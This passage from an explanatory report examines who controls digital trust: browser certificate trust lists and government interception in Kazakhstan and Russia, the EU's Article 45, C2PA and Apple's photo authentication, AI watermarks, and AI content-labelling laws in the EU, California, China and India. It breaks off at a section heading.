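| GlobalSign | 9.0% | 10.3% | 22.0% | 22.1% |
| Sectigo (formerly Comodo) | 40.7% | 12.0% | 6.3% | 4.6% |
| DigiCert | 3.1% | 8.2% | 3.7% | 1.6% |

Let's Encrypt and IdenTrust together had 64.5% of the market at the start of 2024 and 63.4% a year later. IdenTrust had vouched for Let's Encrypt's certificates in the early years, when many browsers did not yet recognize Let's Encrypt, and W3Techs seems to have counted those certificates as IdenTrust's. The jump in Let's Encrypt's recorded share in 2024 therefore does not mean that it took over half the market that year.

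GlobalSign's jump may also be misleading, because part of its 22.1% is probably Google's. W3Techs has no separate entry for Google's certificate authority, and GlobalSign vouches for many of Google's certificates. The Internet Society links the jump to Japan's growing share of the market, since GlobalSign has a Japanese owner.

Market share gives a certificate authority limited power, because a site that Let's Encrypt turned away could get a certificate elsewhere within minutes. But every authority needs browsers to accept its certificates, and most people use one of four browsers. TechnologyChecker's *Chrome Market Share Q3 2026* (2026) gives Chrome 68.6% of human web traffic, Apple's Safari 17.8% and Microsoft's Edge 6.9%. According to TechnologyChecker's *Firefox Market Share Q3 2026* (2026), Firefox has about 3.7%. If the makers of all four rejected an authority, its certificates would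 be useless for about 97% of traffic. Google alone could ruin an authority, because few sites would buy a certificate that fails for two-thirds of their visitors.

The popularity of Let's Encrypt limits the browser makers' power in one way. If it misbehaved as badly as DigiNotar did, removing it overnight would break about two-thirds of websites, so the browser makers would have to remove it slowly or keep trusting it.

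### Kazakhstan's certificate

Browsers' lists of trusted certificate authorities are an obstacle to governments that want to read their citizens' encrypted traffic. In 2015 Kazakhstan passed a law allowing it to intercept this traffic and asked Mozilla to accept a state certificate authority. Sundara Raman, Evdokimov and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Large Scale HTTPS Interception in Kazakhstan*, report that Mozilla refused because the audits were incomplete and it feared the state would use the authority for interception.

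In July 2019 Kazakhstan's government tried to bypass the browser makers. Internet providers sent customers text messages telling them to install a "security certificate" on all their devices, which would add the state's authority to the list each browser trusted. Equipment in the network of state-owned Kazakhtelecom then intercepted connections to certain sites, including Facebook. It presented a false certificate, decrypted the traffic, and passed it on to the real site. People who had installed the state's certificate saw the usual lock symbol, while those who hadn't could not open most of the affected sites.

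Sundara Raman and colleagues tested the 10,000 most popular domains and found that 37 triggered the interception. Twenty belonged to Google and seven to Facebook, and most of the others were social media or communication services. The government said it was protecting people from fraud and hacking, but the choice of targets looks much more like surveillance. Certificate Transparency could not help, because browsers do not require logging for authorities that users add themselves. Browsers let users do this because many companies inspect traffic on their own networks.

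The government switched the system off after three weeks. Two weeks later, Firefox and Chrome began rejecting the state's certificate even on devices whose owners had installed it. The digital rights group EFF reported that Apple blocked it too and that the government called the program a successful pilot it might repeat. The government repeated it in December 2020 with a new certificate, and Mozilla (2020) announced that it, Apple, Google and Microsoft would block that one too.

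The interception continued on a smaller scale. *Kazakhstan*, a study by the internet censorship measurement project OONI, found it on at least 19 networks between 2021 and 2024, affecting at least 14 domains, including several Russian news sites. Firefox rejected the certificates. For almost two years the state used an expired one, so even people who had followed the instructions would have seen errors. Browsers can stop a government from secretly reading pages, but they can't stop it from blocking them. OONI found that Kazakhstan blocked at least 17 news sites and 73 sites offering tools to get around censorship.

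To protect people in Kazakhstan, the browser makers had to overrule users who had installed the state's certificate on their own devices. This was easy to defend because the state had pressured those users and misled them about the certificate's purpose. But the browser makers could use the same power against a certificate that people had good reasons to install.

### Russia's national authority

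After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, sanctions led Western certificate authorities to stop serving some Russian banks and other organizations. These organizations' sites faced browser warnings once their certificates expired. Russia's digital ministry set up a national authority that offered free replacements. Yandex Browser and another Russian browser accepted its certificates, but Chrome, Safari, Edge and Firefox did not. Banks such as Sberbank therefore told customers to switch browsers or install the state's certificate.

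Russia's case is harder to judge than Kazakhstan's. A bank that has lost its certificate for political reasons needs another, and its customers are safer with an encrypted connection. But a browser that accepts the national authority without limits would also accept a false certificate from it for Gmail. Yandex said its browser would accept the national certificates only for sites on a published list, which reduces the danger as long as Yandex can resist pressure to extend the list.

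Foreign browsers are Russians' main protection against such pressure, but they are also part of the system that cut off the banks. Russians can leave that system, though the most convenient alternative depends on their own government.

### Article 45

The European Union tried to change the browser makers' decisions by law. Since 2014 it has had "qualified" website certificates, which name the person or company behind a site and come from authorities that member states supervise. Browser makers had little use for them and had mostly stopped displaying company names, which few users noticed. In 2021 the European Commission proposed requiring browsers to recognize these certificates and show the names, under Article 45 of its revised digital identity regulation.

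Hundreds of security researchers signed an open letter against a near-final text in November 2023. They feared that an authority approved by any of the 27 member states could vouch for any site in the world, and that browser makers would be unable to reject that authority or require more security than the law did. One compromised or compliant authority could then have enabled the kind of interception that Iranians suffered in 2011. Supporters of the text thought people should be able to see who was behind a website and that a few American companies should not have the final say over European certificates.

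The regulation that became law in 2024 still requires browser makers to recognise qualified certificates and display their identity information in a user-friendly way. However, according to its preamble, browser makers remain free to secure domains and encrypt traffic with "the technology they consider most appropriate". A browser could therefore check an ordinary certificate from its own trust list for the connection and a qualified one only for the name it displays. An authority allowed to vouch only for names could not use that permission to intercept traffic.

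Browser makers may also act against a qualified certificate if they have substantiated concerns about a security breach. They must report their reasons in writing to the Commission, the national supervisor, the authority and the certificate's owner. If the supervisor investigates and lets the certificate keep its status, it asks the browser maker to end the measures.

This gives authorities some of the due process that Mozilla's critic wanted for DigiNotar. The same case shows the risk, because the Dutch government first vouched for certificates it disowned a few days later. The final wording is much safer than the researchers had feared, mainly because browser makers can act first and explain afterward. However, the protection for encryption rests partly on the preamble, which helps courts interpret a law but does not create binding rules.

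### Concentrated power in public view

The browser makers' power over website certificates scores about 6 out of 8 on the scale used for the historical cases, between American business credit after 1933 and paper money after 1865. There are only a few trust lists, websites can hardly avoid them, and the browser makers alone decide which authorities to remove. Readers can change browsers, but the new browser's list will contain nearly the same authorities.

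This supports the centralization claim more strongly than the demand claim. Browser companies built the system in the 1990s so that people would be willing to send credit card numbers over the web, which was still new. They anticipated distrust and pursued a commercial opportunity, rather than responding to a public that had lost its trust in websites.

The evidence on capture is more encouraging. The browser makers put DigiNotar and Symantec out of the certificate business and rejected Kazakhstan's certificates, and they explained each decision in public. Certificate Transparency also lets outsiders find false certificates without the issuing authority's cooperation. A site's owner knows which certificates they ordered, so a false one is much easier to expose than a misleading news report.

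However, the browser makers lost little by punishing an authority. A better test would be a serious failure by Google's own authority, because Google would have to decide whether Chrome should reject it, which it has not yet had to do. Other browser makers could act first, but Mozilla, the most independent of them, has long received most of its income from Google for making it Firefox's default search engine. Anyone could see in the logs what Google's authority had done, but Google would still control the browser that two-thirds of visitors use.

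## How are photos and videos authenticated, and who decides what passes?

C2PA authenticates photographs, video and audio with the same kind of certificates as the web. This is harder than authenticating a website, because a web certificate only has to link a key to a domain, while a news picture may pass through a camera, an editing program, a newspaper's website and a social network before it reaches a reader. Each company along the way can add to the picture's recorded history or erase it. Apple has built a rival system in which it signs every authenticated photograph itself. AI companies take the opposite approach and hide marks in the pictures their models make.

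### A news photograph with Content Credentials

Suppose a local newspaper photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports C2PA. The camera creates a signed provenance record, called a Content Credential or manifest, in the image file. The record contains "assertions", which are statements about the picture; a "claim", which connects them to the signer; and a signature, which protects the whole record (C2PA, 2025). Two assertions are required. One lists what has happened to the picture, which so far is only that the camera created it. The other ties the record to the pixels, usually with a hash. Paquin (2025), in *Where are you from*, mentions a secure timestamp and the location as optional additions.

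At the newspaper, a picture editor crops and brightens the photograph. This changes the hash, so the camera's signature no longer matches the file. The editing program therefore checks the camera's record, keeps it as the "parent" of the new version, lists the changes and signs a new record with its own certificate. For a video cut from several clips, the program would list each clip as a "component". If the editor used AI to remove a lamppost, the new record could show that AI was involved and mark the part of the picture it changed. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content* (2026) explains this method.

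A reader can then open the published file in a verification tool, which checks the hash, the signature and the trust list. If everything matches, the reader sees which camera took the picture, which program signed it and what changes that program recorded.

*C2PA Investigations* (2025) describes a photo that the software engineer Rob Pike took with a Leica M11-P. The blogger who received it cropped and brightened it in Adobe's Lightroom. The credentials showed the camera model and a capture date, but the date was wrong because Pike had not set the camera's calendar. The signature was still valid, since it proved only that the camera had recorded that date.

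A successful check shows that nobody has altered the file since the last signature and that the signer is on the list. IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, says the software does not examine the picture for signs of AI. It also cannot tell a malicious change from an innocent one. The World Privacy Forum likewise notes that C2PA's designers did not build it to look for signs of a deepfake.

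The reader also has to rely on the editing program for information about the camera. According to C2PA's *FAQs*, fully checking an earlier version's history requires that version's data, and newspapers seldom publish their uncropped originals. Without the original, the reader can confirm only that the editing program checked it. Editing the picture in a program that doesn't support C2PA also leaves a gap in its history. C2PA says people can still trust such a picture on the strength of the latest signer, but they are then trusting that company about everything that came before.

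### When the record disappears

Removing a record is much easier than forging one. Older implementation guidance from C2PA discourages programs from removing records, but acknowledges that many publishers, including the New York Times, stripped metadata from their images. A social network that compresses uploads may do the same. The reader then sees an ordinary picture with no warning that a record was removed, which helps anyone who wants to cast doubt on a real photograph.

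C2PA's remedy is to keep a copy of the record elsewhere, where people can find it using a watermark or a fingerprint. A watermark is a signal hidden in the pixels that software can read even after moderate changes to the picture. It can contain an identification number that leads to the stored record. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the picture. Unlike an ordinary hash, it stays similar when the picture changes slightly, so a service can search for the closest match.

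Both methods need a database, and whoever runs it could lose or withhold a record. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), calls for more research on how to run these databases and mentions both central and decentralized versions. If every platform used the same central database, its operator would control which pictures stripped of their history could have it restored.

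### Who gets onto the lists

The coalition that writes the standard also decides whose signatures count. Ibrahim says in a statement on a US senator's website that the coalition was founded in 2021 and that its members include Adobe, Microsoft, Sony, Intel and the BBC. It is a project of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open technology projects, and has its own steering committee. Some members, such as Sony, which sells cameras, and Adobe, which sells editing software, therefore help run a system that judges their own products and those of their competitors.

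A camera maker that wants its camera on C2PA's public list of approved products signs a legal agreement with the coalition and submits evidence that the camera follows the C2PA standard and protects its keys. If C2PA's evaluators accept the camera, they add it to the list, and the maker can get certificates from a listed certificate authority. The authority may also ask for live evidence that the camera's software is intact. Each certificate records an assurance level, which shows how much scrutiny the product passed. C2PA does not charge for use of the standard or require companies to join the coalition, but certificate authorities set their own fees.

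Any organization that runs a certificate authority can apply for the trust list. It has to follow C2PA's certificate policy, sign an agreement and show that it complies. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative, a second list covers the services that issue trusted timestamps. Anyone can look up both lists in an online directory, C2PA's Conformance Explorer.

Anyone not on the C2PA list can still sign pictures, but approved verification tools have to consult the list and will not recognize the signer. A volunteer's camera app could follow every technical rule and still fail the check because nobody had paid for a certificate. Tools that still accept signers from the older interim list have to distinguish them from signers on the official list. According to the initiative, C2PA's Verify website still relies on the interim list and will switch to the official list at some point. Until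 then, the site may not recognize a product that appears only on the official list.

C2PA describes this approval process as transparent and unbiased. The published requirements and lists support the claim of transparency. Bias is harder to judge from outside, because a list of approved products does not show who applied and failed, or who didn't apply because of the cost.

### Nikon withdraws its certificates

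On August 27, 2025, Nikon released a software update that let its Z6 III camera sign pictures under the C2PA standard. According to Nikon's announcement, owners requested a certificate through its online service and loaded it onto the camera. Adam Horshack, a photographer, soon found a way to make the camera sign pictures it had not taken.

The method needed no special skill, according to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*. Horshack copied a raw file from another camera onto the Z6 III's memory card, then used the Z6 III's multiple-exposure function to combine it with a black picture. Black adds no light, so the combined image looked like the original file, and the Z6 III gave it a valid signature.

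C2PA tells the public that faking Content Credentials would require breaking current cryptography, which it calls infeasible. That is a fair claim about altering a signed file without invalidating its signature, but Horshack got the camera to sign the wrong picture without breaking the cryptography.

Nikon confirmed the problem on September 4, eight days after the launch. The company said only that it had found an "issue" and suspended the service, in a notice that appears in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025). Later that month, Nikon told customers by email that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued between the launch and the suspension, and that they could no longer use the credentials on their pictures as proof of provenance. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users* and PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve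 the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reproduce parts of the email. According to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*, the company promised to announce when the service would resume.

Nikon admitted its problem far sooner than DigiNotar admitted its own, though Horshack had already made Nikon's public. Nikon's response mainly harmed honest customers. It could not tell from a valid signature whether a picture was real, so it had to stop vouching for all signed pictures.

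How well revocation works also depends on the software that checks pictures. Horshack showed that other verification sites still accepted the falsified images, according to heise online's *Photo news*. C2PA recommends that signed records include proof that the certificate was valid at the time of signing, but an offline camera cannot get that proof when it signs.

Trusted timestamps add another difficulty because they let software keep accepting pictures signed before a revocation. That makes sense if a key was stolen, but if the camera was faulty from the start, the software could keep accepting fakes.

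### Apple's digital negative

In the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, which went on sale in September 2026, the sensor signs the raw pixels before the operating system receives them. Apple calls this design Apple Reference Image. Leica, Sony and Nikon use C2PA in their cameras, and Google uses it in the Pixel 10 phone (Rechsteiner, *«Apple Reference Image»*, 2026). Apple (2026) argues that such systems sign pictures too late, because an attacker who controls the operating system could replace a picture before the camera's software finishes processing it.

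The photographer has to turn the feature on and choose Reference mode, which restarts the sensor so that its own software cannot change the pixels. Each sensor created a private key in the factory and never releases it, and Apple certifies only the matching public key. When the photographer takes a picture, the sensor immediately signs the data. A separate security chip signs a few details that the sensor cannot supply, such as the zoom and focal length. The phone stores all this as a "digital negative".

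An iPhone collects a signed timestamp from Apple's servers every 15 minutes on average, and another after each picture, because the phone's own clock could be wrong. Suppose it receives one at 2:00 p.m., takes a picture at 2:10 and receives the next at 2:12. The two timestamps prove that the phone took the picture during those 12 minutes. If the phone had no network connection from 2:00 to 11:00, the timestamps would only place the picture within those nine hours, which may be too vague to settle a dispute about a two-hour protest. If Apple cannot verify the earlier timestamp, it uses March 31, 2026, a date before the feature existed.

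The raw data are not yet a viewable picture. If the photographer decides to "develop" the negative, the phone sends it to Private Cloud Compute, servers that Apple says it designed so that even its own staff cannot see the data. TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026) explains that the servers check both signatures and confirm that the sensor and security chip belong to the same phone and that approved software is handling the picture. The servers then do only the processing needed to make the picture viewable, and Apple's signing service signs the result.

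The photographer gets an ordinary, editable photograph and a signed reference image. Any change to the reference image breaks its signature. If a politician's office erased a person from the ordinary photograph, that person would still be in the reference image. The negative moves to the deleted photos and disappears after 30 days unless the photographer recovers it.

Few people can use the system so far. It works only with the main camera on the two Pro models. According to Pogorelec's *Apple is building photo verification for the people who need it most* (2026), it was unavailable in China at launch because of regulatory requirements, and phones in the European Union could not capture reference images, though users there could develop and view them. Viewing one requires the 2026 version of Apple's operating systems. Other companies' apps can display reference images on those systems, according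 to iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative'* (2026).

### One signature for every photographer

Every reference image has the same Apple signature, so a reader can learn that an iPhone took the picture, but not which iPhone or who owned it. *Apple's Verified Photography System* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Apple's explanation that photographers in conflict zones should not have to give up anonymity to prove that a picture is authentic.

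This is an advantage, though Apple's comparison is a little unfair to C2PA, because the core C2PA standard does not name people or organizations. Some groups are developing extensions that do. A C2PA certificate may still identify a device, and WITNESS, a human rights organization, has published a report on the surveillance risks.

Schneier writes that Apple's system can also verify that several pictures came from the same iPhone, but Apple promises in its paper that an outside observer cannot tell whether any two reference images came from the same device. Apple's revocation service can link pictures from the same device because it keeps a private record of which sensor took each one, which it needs to revoke them. The service has no access to the images themselves.

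Photographers can also reveal more than they intend. One of Schneier's readers quotes Apple's warning that a Reference mode photo shared before it is developed may include the phone's serial number and the full frame, even if the photographer zoomed in. To hide a witness at the edge of the scene, the photographer would have to develop the photo before sharing it.

### Sam Gregory's assessment

In *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Gregory (2026) credits Apple for its sensor-level signatures, for separating trust in a picture from the photographer's identity, and for planning how to respond when the system fails. Gregory calls the method of capture "the most reliable yet seen". This is an expert view but not a detached one, because Gregory works at WITNESS, helped to develop C2PA's guiding principles, and received a briefing from Apple before the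 launch.

Gregory's history of the field gives some support to the claim that distrust creates demand for verification. About fifteen years ago, after people dismissed real footage from Syria and elsewhere as fake, WITNESS and its partners began building an app that could help prove a recording was real. They urged large technology companies, including Apple, to put something similar in every camera. Gregory says they were too early, and that AI has since made the problem far more urgent. Distrust therefore led to small, voluntary verifiers well before it led to Apple's.

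Besides checking signatures, Apple's system uses an AI model to examine the raw data and give each picture a confidence score, based on whether the data have the physical characteristics of Apple's sensors. If a series of pictures from one sensor drifts too far from what Apple expects, Apple can revoke every picture from that sensor. The company keeps the model's workings private, which Gregory finds defensible because forgers could use the details to get around the model.

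It also means that outsiders can't check how often the model is wrong. Even a very accurate model could raise many false alarms if fraud is rare. Suppose photographers develop 10 million reference images, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. If the model flags 99% of the frauds and only one in 10,000 of the genuine pictures, it will flag 990 frauds and about 1,000 genuine pictures, so roughly half of the flagged pictures will be genuine. Apple can reduce the problem by waiting for several suspicious pictures from one sensor before acting, but a damaged sensor might produce a series of odd pictures.

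Apple says it allows pictures to be revoked because "no security system is perfect" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Apple Reference Image*). A picture can therefore lose its status years after publication. Phones keep a list of revoked pictures and check it locally, so nobody learns which picture a reader is viewing. One of Schneier's readers asked what would stop someone from declaring a journalist's phone compromised in order to invalidate the evidence on it. Apple could revoke one photographer's pictures based on a score that nobody else can calculate, whereas Nikon had to tell its customers about a flaw that anyone with the camera could reproduce.

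Outside experts can examine Apple's server software, and Apple records every version in a transparency log. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) reverse-engineered the part of the system that runs on mobile devices and used it to send its own queries to the servers. Apple (2026) has also published an outside audit of its controls over how it sets up the servers, covering the year to April 2026. Both the study and the audit predate Reference Image. Inspecting the software could reveal a secret change to the way Apple develops pictures, but not whether Apple had a good reason to revoke a picture.

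Gregory also notes that Apple's paper does not specify whether the fraud model checks for photographs of screens. A forger could display an AI-generated picture on a good monitor and photograph it in Reference mode. The sensor would correctly sign what it recorded, and unless the fraud model caught the picture, the forger would have Apple's signature on a fake without hacking anything. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers on Hacker News and Reddit raised the same objection and pointed out that the promise of anonymity depends on Apple's servers.

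### Watermarks that only the issuer can read

Companies can mark AI-generated pictures instead of real ones. Google's SynthID hides a watermark in content that AI has made or edited. Apple rejected the shared standard for photographs, but it plans to support SynthID for AI edits in a software update in late 2026 and to include its markers in most edited images.

Reading a watermark requires a detector, and companies have good reason to limit access to theirs. Young and colleagues warn of "oracle attacks", in which an attacker changes a few pixels, tests the picture, and repeats this until the detector no longer finds the watermark. The same method could help add a false watermark to a real photograph. Young and colleagues recommend extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or unique keys, before a company opens its detector to the public.

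When an AI company keeps its watermark detector private, only the company can check whether a picture has its watermark. Suppose a fake picture of a candidate spreads two days before an election, and journalists ask the company whether its model made it. The company would have a reason to deny it, since admitting it would be embarrassing, and nobody else could check the denial. Even an honest denial wouldn't show that the picture was real, because it could have come from another company's model or from a free one that adds no watermark. Watermarks in text are even weaker, because rewording a passage can remove them.

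### Which combinations work, and how they can mislead

Young and colleagues found two combinations of methods that let a checker confirm a picture's origin with near certainty. The checker can validate a C2PA record that a secure system created and signed, or use a hidden watermark to recover such a record after someone has stripped it from the file. They do not consider fingerprints reliable enough for this purpose, though fingerprints can help an investigator examine a doubtful picture by hand.

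By this standard, an ordinary camera without an internet connection does not qualify, even if its signature is valid, because its owner has physical access and may be able to tamper with it, as Horshack did by simpler means. Young and colleagues conclude that cameras need secure hardware, and Apple's sensor and security chip are an ambitious version of such hardware. C2PA's newer certificates record how secure the signing device was, so verification tools can treat more secure cameras differently from less secure ones.

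Accurate signals can still mislead people. Young and colleagues describe "reversal attacks", which make real content appear synthetic or synthetic content appear real. For example, someone could use an AI program to retouch a small patch of sky in a genuine photograph of police beating a protester. The program would add a correct record that AI had edited the picture, but anyone who saw only the label "edited with AI" might dismiss the beating as invented. Conversely, photographing an AI picture on a screen can make it appear real.

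Young and colleagues recommend that verification sites show where a picture was edited and include thumbnails of the pictures used to make it. A viewer could then see, for example, that AI had changed only the sky. But this helps only people who open the details, and most people scrolling through a feed will see only a short label.

The study also suggests that makers of public tools consider showing only high-confidence results. Weaker signals would go to forensic investigators or be clearly distinguished from stronger ones. This would reduce confusion, but it would also favor the makers of expensive, secure devices and leave the public more dependent on experts with special access. Microsoft helped found C2PA, so it has an interest in the study's advice that platforms display C2PA records by default. The study nevertheless openly describes the technology's weaknesses, including those of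 ordinary cameras that follow the C2PA standard.

### How concentrated is media authentication?

The table below applies the four measures of centralization to these systems, using the same scale as for the historical cases. The last row covers watermarks with private detectors.

| System | How many verifiers? | Compulsory? | Could users leave? | Who could withdraw approval? | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
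| C2PA | Separate authorities under one official trust list (1) | No (0) | Yes, but tools do not recognize unlisted signers (1) | C2PA for authorities, and authorities for products (2) | 4 |
| Apple Reference Image | One company (2) | No (0) | Partly, since other systems exist but cannot vouch for these pictures (1) | Apple (2) | 5 |
| Private watermarks | One company for each watermark (1) | Often automatic for users of the AI tool (1) | No, since nobody else can read the mark (2) | Each company, for its own watermark (1) | 5 |

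All three score lower than the browser makers' control of web certificates, which got about 6. The totals measure how each system distributes power among its users, not how many users it has. Apple's score of 5 applies to an optional mode on two phone models. None of these systems is yet a full central verifier, because most people can take, publish and believe pictures without them.

Compulsion is the measure most likely to change. If the large social networks refused to carry pictures without a recognized C2PA record, C2PA would score 2 for compulsion and 2 for the difficulty of leaving. Its total would rise from 4 to 7 without any change in its technology or membership, matching the total for American paper money after 1865.

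### Why an optional system may become hard to avoid

People may come to distrust unsigned pictures even if no platform requires signatures. Suppose 90% of the pictures in a news feed are genuine, and no fake has a valid signature. If only 5% of the genuine pictures are signed, an unsigned picture still has about a 90% chance of being genuine. If 95% of them are signed, the chance falls to about 31%, because fakes make up a much larger share of the pictures left unsigned.

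Young and colleagues want companies to prevent people from discrediting legitimate pictures that lack provenance, partly by displaying provenance better and educating the public. Education can correct exaggerated suspicion but can do little about the suspicion in this example, which is reasonable. People would doubt pictures from someone with an old phone, or from a photographer who had removed the record for safety, because others had chosen to sign theirs.

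People may not actively decide whether to sign their pictures, since most leave their phone's settings as they are. A few manufacturers could therefore raise the share of signed pictures very quickly by turning signing on for everyone. Apple's system is still opt-in, and it needs a custom sensor that small developers can't produce. WITNESS and its partners could build a capture app, but an app can sign only the data that the phone's operating system passes to it. Independent verifiers therefore depend more on hardware makers as the standard of proof rises.

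Open standards work against this concentration. Any company can use C2PA's specification without a license fee, and anyone can write software that reads the records. A developer who disagreed with the official trust list could publish a tool that uses another, though the tool would not count as approved. The Starling Lab, which develops ways to authenticate digital records, combines open provenance standards with decentralized storage so that no single body controls the data. Decentralized storage makes records harder to delete or alter, but somebody still has to decide whose signatures to believe.

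Competition between Apple and C2PA may be a stronger protection. Before the launch, PhotoWorkout's *The iPhone Is Getting a 'This Is Real' Button in iOS 27* warned that Apple could create a system that did not work with anyone else's. That would inconvenience newspapers, which would have to handle two kinds of proof. But a photographer who lost Apple's approval could buy a Leica, and a camera maker that C2PA rejected could cite Apple as evidence that good authentication does not require C2PA's consent.

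The rivalry protects photographers only if readers can see both kinds of proof. On the web, browser makers ended up with the power because their software displayed the result of the check. Social networks and phone makers are in a similar position with pictures because they decide whether to keep a record, which signers to recognize and how prominent to make a warning. A photographer could have valid signatures from both Apple and C2PA and still look untrustworthy to most readers if the largest platforms displayed neither.

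## Could provenance laws become a means of political control?

Provenance records were at first optional for photographers and publishers, but governments have started to require them. China's labelling rules took effect in September 2025 and India's in February 2026. The European Union's and California's rules took effect on August 2, 2026.

All four laws mainly cover AI output. A company whose software makes a picture has to mark the picture as artificial, and the mark describes the software rather than the person using it. A different kind of law could require people to attach their names to whatever they film or write, which would help a government find its critics. Whether provenance laws threaten political freedom depends largely on how easily a law about labeling AI output could be turned into one about identifying people.

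### Four sets of rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to add machine-readable marks to the audio, images, video and text their systems produce. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake, or to write published text on a matter of public interest, must tell the audience that they used AI. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's summary *EU AI Act* (2026), new systems had to comply at once, while systems already on the market had until December 2 to add the marks.

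The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out how companies can comply. Most AI output needs both digitally signed metadata and a hidden watermark. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark, and very short text needs neither. Companies must also offer a tool that detects their marks, generally free of charge. The code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it are likely to face closer questioning from regulators. According to the European Commission (2026), 266 organizations had signed by November 18, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

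*AI Content Must Now Carry a Label. Cameras Are Next* (Katz, 2026) describes the three phases of California's AI Transparency Act. Since August, AI companies with more than a million monthly users have had to embed marks and offer a free detection tool. From January 2027, large platforms must show users the provenance data attached to content and may not strip it out. From 2028, new cameras, phones and voice recorders must add provenance data by default, though their owners may be able to turn this off. Katz works for a company that sells provenance technology and stands to gain from such laws.

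China's rules require more of platforms. AI services must add a visible label to their output, along with hidden metadata containing the service's name or code and a number for the item. Social platforms must check uploads for this metadata. They label an item as AI-generated if they find the metadata, as possibly AI-generated if they find none but the user declares the item synthetic, and as suspected AI content if they have neither but detect traces of AI. A user can ask an AI service for a copy without the visible label, but the service must then record who received it and keep that record for at least six months.

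India's rules require services that make realistic synthetic media to label it and, where technically feasible, to embed a permanent identifier showing which service made it. Platforms with more than five million registered users in India must ask people who upload material whether it is synthetic, check their answers with technical tools, and label synthetic material. The amendment that added these requirements also cut the time platforms have to obey a court or government removal order from 36 hours to three.

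| Place | Who must mark content | What the mark identifies | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI companies, and those who publish deepfakes or certain AI text | AI output, with the company's name optional | National market surveillance authorities | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower) |
| California | Large AI companies, and device makers from 2028 | The AI system or device | The attorney general and local government lawyers | $5,000 per violation, with each day counting separately |
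| China | AI services, platforms and people who post AI content | The AI service and the item's number | Platforms, internet regulators and police | Set by other laws, such as those on cybersecurity |
| India | AI services, and large platforms using their users' declarations | The service that made the content | Platforms and the government | Loss of the platform's protection from liability for users' posts |

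None of the four requires a person who films something without AI to put their name in the file. China comes closest to identifying people, but through a separate law. Since 2023, that law has required services that generate synthetic media to verify their users' real identities, for example with a phone number or identity card. An item's number could therefore lead to a named account if the service kept records linking the two. India's rules require services to warn users that if they break the law, the service could disclose their identity to a victim who complains.

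### Regulators' reasons

The European Commission justifies labelling in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) on the grounds that people who can recognize AI content are harder to deceive and manipulate. Bontcheva and colleagues also cite fraud, impersonation and declining trust in information. Katz gives the example of an elderly woman in Ontario who lost her life savings in 2025 to a scam that began with a Facebook advertisement showing a deepfake of Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister.

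If the swindlers had made the video with a system that marked its output, Facebook could have detected the mark and warned her. But they could have used a system that adds no marks, so the laws will work better against careless swindlers than determined ones.

Marking rules also have an advantage over laws against false news, because no official has to decide what is true. A satirical AI video can stay online with a label, and a false statement that a person wrote without AI needs no mark. A minister who disliked a news story could not use Article 50 to order a correction.

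Provenance rules are spreading partly because governments borrow from one another. In the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the experts who led the EU's work on marking say that California's law helped them define and negotiate their own rules. This borrowing lets companies build one system for both markets. It also gives less free governments respectable laws to cite, as Malaysia and Kyrgyzstan cited European laws when they proposed laws against false news.

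### From marking a file to naming a person

A mark that contains no name can still help identify someone. Suppose an anonymous critic uses AI to make a video of the president as a puppet. The police run the video through several companies' detection tools, which the EU code requires signatories to let law enforcement use without charge or limit. One tool recognizes its company's watermark, and the metadata show when the video was made. The police can then demand that company's account records instead of searching among dozens of companies. They could catch a blackmailer the same way, so whether this becomes a means of political control depends on what the country treats as a crime and whether a judge has to approve the demand.

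The EU code limits this a little. Companies may keep logs only of what their systems produce, and only for a limited time. The code also states that it creates no general duty to record users' prompts. But a company already has the names and payment details of its paying customers.

Identifying people who don't use AI would take more steps:

1. AI companies mark what their systems make.
2. Large platforms read the marks and show them to users.
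3. New cameras and phones mark everything they record by default.
4. Platforms or officials treat unmarked material as suspect, or platforms refuse to carry it.
5. The government recognizes marks only from people who have registered their identity.

California has enacted the first three steps, although the second and third are not yet in force. The EU has enacted the first. The fourth could happen without any law, because once most genuine pictures carry a record, people have good reason to doubt those that don't. Katz welcomes this and expects unmarked material to attract more scrutiny. Katz suggests that an unexplained gap could raise a question in court about someone who could have signed a recording and did not. A photographer who turned signing off to protect a witness would face the same question, and might have to identify the witness to answer it.

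The fifth step needs a deliberate political decision. In the United States it would run into the constitutional protection of anonymous speech, which the Supreme Court used in 1995 to strike down an Ohio ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. Other countries have weaker protections or none.

California's legislators tried to keep people's identities out of the system. The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) forbids detection tools to reveal "personal provenance data", and its amendment, *AB 853*, defines the data that platforms must disclose as data that cannot reasonably be associated with a particular user. However, the amendment's definition of personal provenance data excludes information in a digital signature. If a photographer's software put the photographer's name in the signature, the ban on revealing personal data might not cover the name.

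Legislators can also change such definitions fairly easily. The California Assembly's *SB 1000*, an analysis of a 2026 bill, describes a proposal to drop the term "personal provenance data" and extend the Act to all generative AI systems. Dropping the term may only be meant to simplify the wording, but the privacy rule depends on that term.

### The filmmaker's clip

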